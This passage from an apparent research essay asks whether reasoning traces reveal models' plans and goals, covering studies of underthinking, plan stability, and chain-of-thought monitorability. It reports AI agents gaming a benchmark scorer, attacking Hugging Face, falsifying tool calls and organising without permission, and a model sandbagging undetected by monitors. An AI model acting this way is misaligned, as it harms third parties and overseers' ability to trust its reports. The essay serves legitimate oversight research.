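QwQ-32B was more extreme on a set of 50 formulas with undefined variables. Every response expressed doubt, on average within the first two paragraphs, but none declined to answer.

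After voicing their doubts, the models reread the question, guessed what the user might have meant and tried one assumption after another. DeepSeek-R1 used "alternatively" about 17 times per response on the altered GSM8K problems, compared with fewer than 2 on the originals. No approach that ends in a definite number can succeed on the altered problems, so each switch between such approaches is justified. The models switch prematurely when they abandon the idea that the problem is unsolvable.

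This is weaker evidence about plans than it may seem, because a suspicion contains no steps, and "maybe I'm missing something" may be a passing remark that the model also makes on solvable problems. Measuring doubt in the same way on the original problems would show how much of it is routine. The models also date from early 2025. Still, a model can apparently write something correct in its second paragraph that has little effect on its conclusion.

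Fan and colleagues attribute the long responses to training that rewards correct answers without limiting length enough. Training only on problems that have answers would also do little to teach a model to stop and decline to answer.

### Why an early plan may fail to predict later text

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer an explanation for weak early plans. By a plan they mean information about future text in a model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes internally, and not a written statement. Their argument treats the model as choosing among whole responses $s$, given the text so far, $I$:

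$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

The prior $P(s)$ reflects which responses are common in that kind of task. The likelihood $P(I \mid s)$ measures how well a response fits the text so far. Human writing differs slightly from the text a model produces, so a human prompt leaves the model uncertain about which response fits, and the prior dominates. As the model adds its own text, the likelihood becomes sharper and outweighs the prior. The plan shifts as this happens, so activations near the start poorly predict text that comes much later. The plan eventually settles, and activations should then predict later text better.

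Yan and colleagues tested this by having two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, write sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights. They then tried to predict later guesses from the models' activations. Predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, predictions improved as the sequence grew, eventually accounting for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's.

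Repetition may explain the improvement more simply than planning. The models always picked the most likely token, which can make a sequence repeat, and a repeating sequence is easy to predict without any plan. Yan and colleagues also fitted each regression for a fixed position to only 69 sequences, with more than 3,500 activation values per sequence, which could exaggerate the fit.

In a second experiment, the models were given 64 random numbers and continued the series. They then continued again from their own 64 numbers. If human or external text causes the initial bias, the first new number should be closer to the true average when the models continue from their own numbers. For Llama, it was significantly closer in three of seven conditions and significantly further away in two. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant. The first numbers were often biased, as the theory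 predicts, but the comparison only weakly supports the claim that self-generated text removes the bias.

### Does resampling support the argument?

The resampling results don't contradict Yan and colleagues. Bogdan and colleagues found that replacing a planning sentence often changes the answer, so at least some plans affect later text. But they averaged over plans from all parts of the trace, and that average could be high even if early plans have much less effect than later ones, as the theory predicts.

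Unlike a hidden plan, a written one also stays in the input while the model recomputes its activations with every new token. According to Yan and colleagues, the model's own text makes its plan settle, so writing a plan down could itself stabilise it.

A plan can strongly influence the answer even when the activations before it predict the answer poorly. Suppose a model is equally likely to write plan A or plan B, and each leads to a different answer. The choice strongly affects the answer, but it can't be predicted from the earlier activations. The traces in *Thought Anchors* involved this kind of randomness, while the height sequences didn't.

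The trace about 66666 partly fits the theory. The model began with a familiar shortcut that gave the wrong answer, and later corrected it. But the chance of a right answer had been falling until sentence 13, when the model wrote down a new plan and the chance jumped. A gradual shift driven by accumulating text would not by itself produce that jump. Yan and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to free text.

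## Can a reasoning trace be read as the pursuit of a goal?

A written plan can affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't carry it out, so the plan alone doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal. The model's later steps are better evidence. They suggest that models try to solve the problem fairly consistently, but pursue the subgoals they name along the way much less consistently and often keep reasoning after they have an answer.

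### Four signs of goal pursuit

A reader who sees "I'll make a 2 first and then a 12" will probably take it as an intention. Four kinds of behaviour would support that reading:

- **Persistence:** the model keeps working towards a result while it can still reach it.
- **Return after interruption:** after a digression, the model goes back to the unfinished work.
- **Change of means:** the model tries another route when the current one fails, and switches less often when the current one is going well.
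- **Stopping:** the model stops once it has the result.

These signs concern only behaviour, so a model could show all of them without wanting anything or having any experiences.

The answer also depends on which goal is meant. The main goal in a trace is to solve the problem, and the subgoals are only means to it. When Qwen3-8B planned to make 3 from 8, 8 and 11, which is impossible, it had to drop that subgoal to solve the puzzle. Dropping a reachable subgoal can also make sense if another route is more likely to work. An abandoned subgoal is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't pursuing the main goal. Dropping good and bad subgoals equally often would be stronger evidence.

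### How well do traces fit?

Examples of models persisting on the main goal are easy to find. QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 thoughts on the ellipse problem before it guessed. But models also kept working on school problems that lacked a necessary fact, even after writing that the problems might be unsolvable. A model with a strong habit of producing answers would look persistent in both cases.

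The evidence on whether models return to what they abandon is mixed. In the 24 Game, Qwen3-8B went back to about seven in ten abandoned branches but rarely resumed an abandoned subgoal. Even a model trying combinations haphazardly would revisit some branches by accident, because four numbers allow a limited number of sensible combinations.

A change of approach is better evidence that a model is pursuing a goal if it depends on how the current approach is going. If Qwen3-8B switched regardless of its progress, the share of its switches that leave dead ends would roughly match the share of the trace spent in them. On ZebraLogic, 58% of the steps with switch words left a branch that couldn't succeed. Dead ends took up 25% of the tokens in finished traces and 58% in unfinished ones, so the overall share is between the two. Switch words therefore seem somewhat more common in dead ends than elsewhere.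 This is a rough estimate, because it compares a share of steps with a share of tokens and most switch words don't mark a real abandonment.

Reasoning models are worst at stopping. Checking an answer is reasonable when a model is unsure of it, but uncertainty hardly explains why a model would produce 13 solutions to 2 + 3. To judge whether a model has gone on too long, researchers need to know when it settled on its answer.

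### When does the answer stop changing?

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning trace after each sentence, added the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and recorded how the model continued. They also recorded the model's answer without any reasoning.

The table shows how often this forced answer stayed the same from beginning to end. For the first four tasks, the ranges cover four Qwen3 models and GPT-oss 20B at two levels of reasoning effort.

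| Task | Answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple choice, four options | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 8–31% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 39% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36% |
| AIME 2026 | 27% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases. That average includes tool choice, where the answer hardly ever changed. In mathematics, the source of most evidence on underthinking, the answer usually changed.

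An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was unnecessary. With four options, a random first guess has a one-in-four chance of matching the final answer, even if the final answer depends entirely on the reasoning. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points on multiple choice and by 60 points in mathematics.

Datta and colleagues tracked answers without marking where the approach changed, but their method could help interpret some thought switches. If a model switches approaches and the forced answer is the same before and after, the model may already have settled on that answer and be using the second approach to check it. In that case, it lost little by leaving the first approach, even if that approach was viable.

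However, a forced answer can stay the same while something important changes. For multiple choice, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most likely option, so their measure would miss a rise in its probability from 30% to 95%. A plan may also not affect the forced answer until the model has acted on it. In the problem about 66666, deciding to convert the number to decimal made the correct answer much more likely, but the model would probably still have answered 20 if forced to answer immediately afterward. For this reason, Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue to the end when they measured the influence of plans.

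Forced answers are also unstable. In mathematics they changed 7 to 14 times per trace on average, but only 1 to 3 times after Datta and colleagues filtered out changes that didn't last.

They describe reasoning after the last change as a possible explanation of a decision already made. Some of it may instead be checking that found no error. To see how much of the reasoning they could remove, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to predict when the answer had settled, and stopped the trace there. With one version of the classifier, Qwen3-4B used about 500 fewer tokens per mathematics problem and lost 1.3 points of accuracy, but cutting 861 tokens, or 42% of the reasoning, lowered accuracy by 7.7 points.

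### The case against reading traces as thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that users should not treat a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. Training usually rewards only the answer, so nothing ensures that the steps before it are valid. They accept that some passages may look like reasoning but think the resemblance could be accidental.

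Their best evidence comes from experiments with mazes. Their group trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm before giving a path. Because the algorithm follows fixed rules, a program could check whether the steps were valid and led to that path. Valid steps were only loosely correlated with correct paths. The group then trained other models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the steps for a different one. These models did as well as the originals or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than what the steps meant.

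The length of a trace could also mislead. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces when the start and goal were in open space with no walls between them. Someone who took length as a sign of effort would conclude that this trivial task was very hard.

Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a study of people who couldn't check the answers themselves. Seeing a trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

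The maze results show that a model can benefit from writing text that makes no sense as a solution to its problem. It's less clear that these results apply to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing before learning to reason at length. In the robotics experiment described earlier, at least, the content of the reasoning affected the robot's actions as a human reader would expect.

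Their position is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. They don't object to research on how the tokens help the model, and they cite Bogdan and colleagues as an example of such research. They exclude tool calls because a command sent to another program has a meaning outside the model.

### The case for watching stated intentions

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, can help people oversee AI systems even though the traces are incomplete. A monitor, usually another model, reads the trace and flags signs of misconduct. Models caught exploiting a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

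A model might reveal its intentions in its reasoning trace for two reasons. The first is that hard tasks require it to write. As a transformer produces a token, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, although people may not understand it. The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This is less dependable, because training or the model's knowledge of the monitor could change the habit.

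Both sides start from the fact that training doesn't usually score the trace directly. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that the steps may be invalid. Korbak and colleagues point out that the model also has little pressure to make its reasoning look good, so a trace may contain intentions that training would discourage in an answer. Both conclusions can be true, because a trace may be a poor argument for an answer and still contain useful evidence of misconduct.

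Finding an intention to misbehave in a trace is stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose that 1% of an agent's runs involve misconduct, and that the intention appears in the trace in 60% of those runs but in only 0.5% of the others. Finding it then raises the probability of misconduct from 1% to about 55%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 0.4%. These numbers are invented, but Korbak and colleagues also warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety.

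Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two measures of how well people can follow a trace. Legibility is whether a person can understand the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They had a language model rate traces from several leading models on hard tests, and both scored high. But a clear, complete explanation written after the model had settled on its answer could also score well. Emmons and colleagues present the measures as a supplement to tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

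### More than one voice?

A trace might also not follow a single plan because it resembles a discussion. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with similar models not trained for long reasoning. They used 8,262 problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label conversational behaviour in the traces.

On the same problems, after adjusting for trace length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. The differences between QwQ-32B and its counterpart were even larger. On this view, an abandoned plan may be one that was proposed from one perspective and rejected from another.

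Kambhampati and colleagues object that analyses of this kind don't connect the story in the text to the result. But Kim and colleagues have some experimental evidence. When they strengthened a feature in a distilled model's activations that is associated with expressing surprise in conversation, the model's accuracy improved. Small models also learned faster under reinforcement learning if they had first trained on dialogues instead of monologues.

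These experiments suggest that a conversational style can help, but they don't show that separate perspectives compete inside the model. DeepSeek-R1 had trained on conversational example traces, which may explain part of its behaviour. Many apparent disagreements may also be routine corrections, since Lee, Queen and Zou found that in most passages opening with "wait", the model rechecks a single calculation or claim. Kim and colleagues define a society of thought as text that simulates an exchange, so their account doesn't require several agents inside one model.

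### How METR inferred the motives of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did and why. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research.

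They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. Within hours, some found how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

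These agents' reasoning and messages show why they continued. Given their false belief about the scorer, going on was a reasonable way to pursue a passing score. Someone who saw only their actions might conclude that they had failed to stop after reaching their goal. One agent also abandoned the subgoal of inserting code into the scorer when a way into Hugging Face appeared, but it kept its larger goal. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, it considered the new project more important.

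METR used more than the agents' reasoning as evidence. Its transcripts, about 1,300 in all, also recorded actions, and it had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Actions and messages to other agents have effects outside the model, so the objection from Kambhampati and colleagues largely does not apply to them.

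The evidence still has weaknesses. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified tool calls, although every case METR found was a small, obvious test. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. Most of the others used an internal model that METR couldn't query, so the investigators couldn't rerun it from a chosen point to test whether a stated reason had made any difference.

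Many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions but showed little sign of trying to hide their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning, which would fit the argument from Korbak and colleagues. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although The Decoder reports that METR had earlier called for inquiries into that and into the "motives" behind such incidents.

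### OpenAI's newer model reveals less

Reasoning traces may become less useful as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it deliberately underperformed without its monitors detecting it. The system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models.

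OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, but it concludes that developers need ways to examine a model's behaviour beyond reading its reasoning.

If monitorability were lower in the invented example, with only 20% of the runs with misconduct containing a statement of intent instead of 60%, the absence of a statement would lower the probability of misconduct from 1% to just 0.8%. Finding one would still raise it to about 29%.

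### What a reader can infer from a plan

A stated plan gives a reader steps to look for and may well influence what the model does next, but it doesn't reliably predict what the model will do, especially for subgoals. An agent's plan is stronger evidence of its goal if the agent then spends time or takes risks to carry it out. A stated intention to cheat deserves investigation even if the next few steps look harmless.

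When a model drops a plan, the reader can't assume that the plan failed or that the model's goal changed. If the trace gives a reason, the reader should check it, because models sometimes reject approaches that would have worked. The model may also return to the plan, so if an agent plans to cheat and then drops the plan, a monitor should keep watching for cheating.

A reader can infer even less when a model changes approach without comment. In Qwen3-8B's puzzle traces, most switches away from viable approaches came with no assessment of the old approach, so silence alone is not a sign of concealment. The answer may already have been determined, or another continuation may have been slightly more likely at that point. A reader with access to the model can resample from the point of the switch to see whether it affected the outcome. Other readers have to judge from what the model does next.
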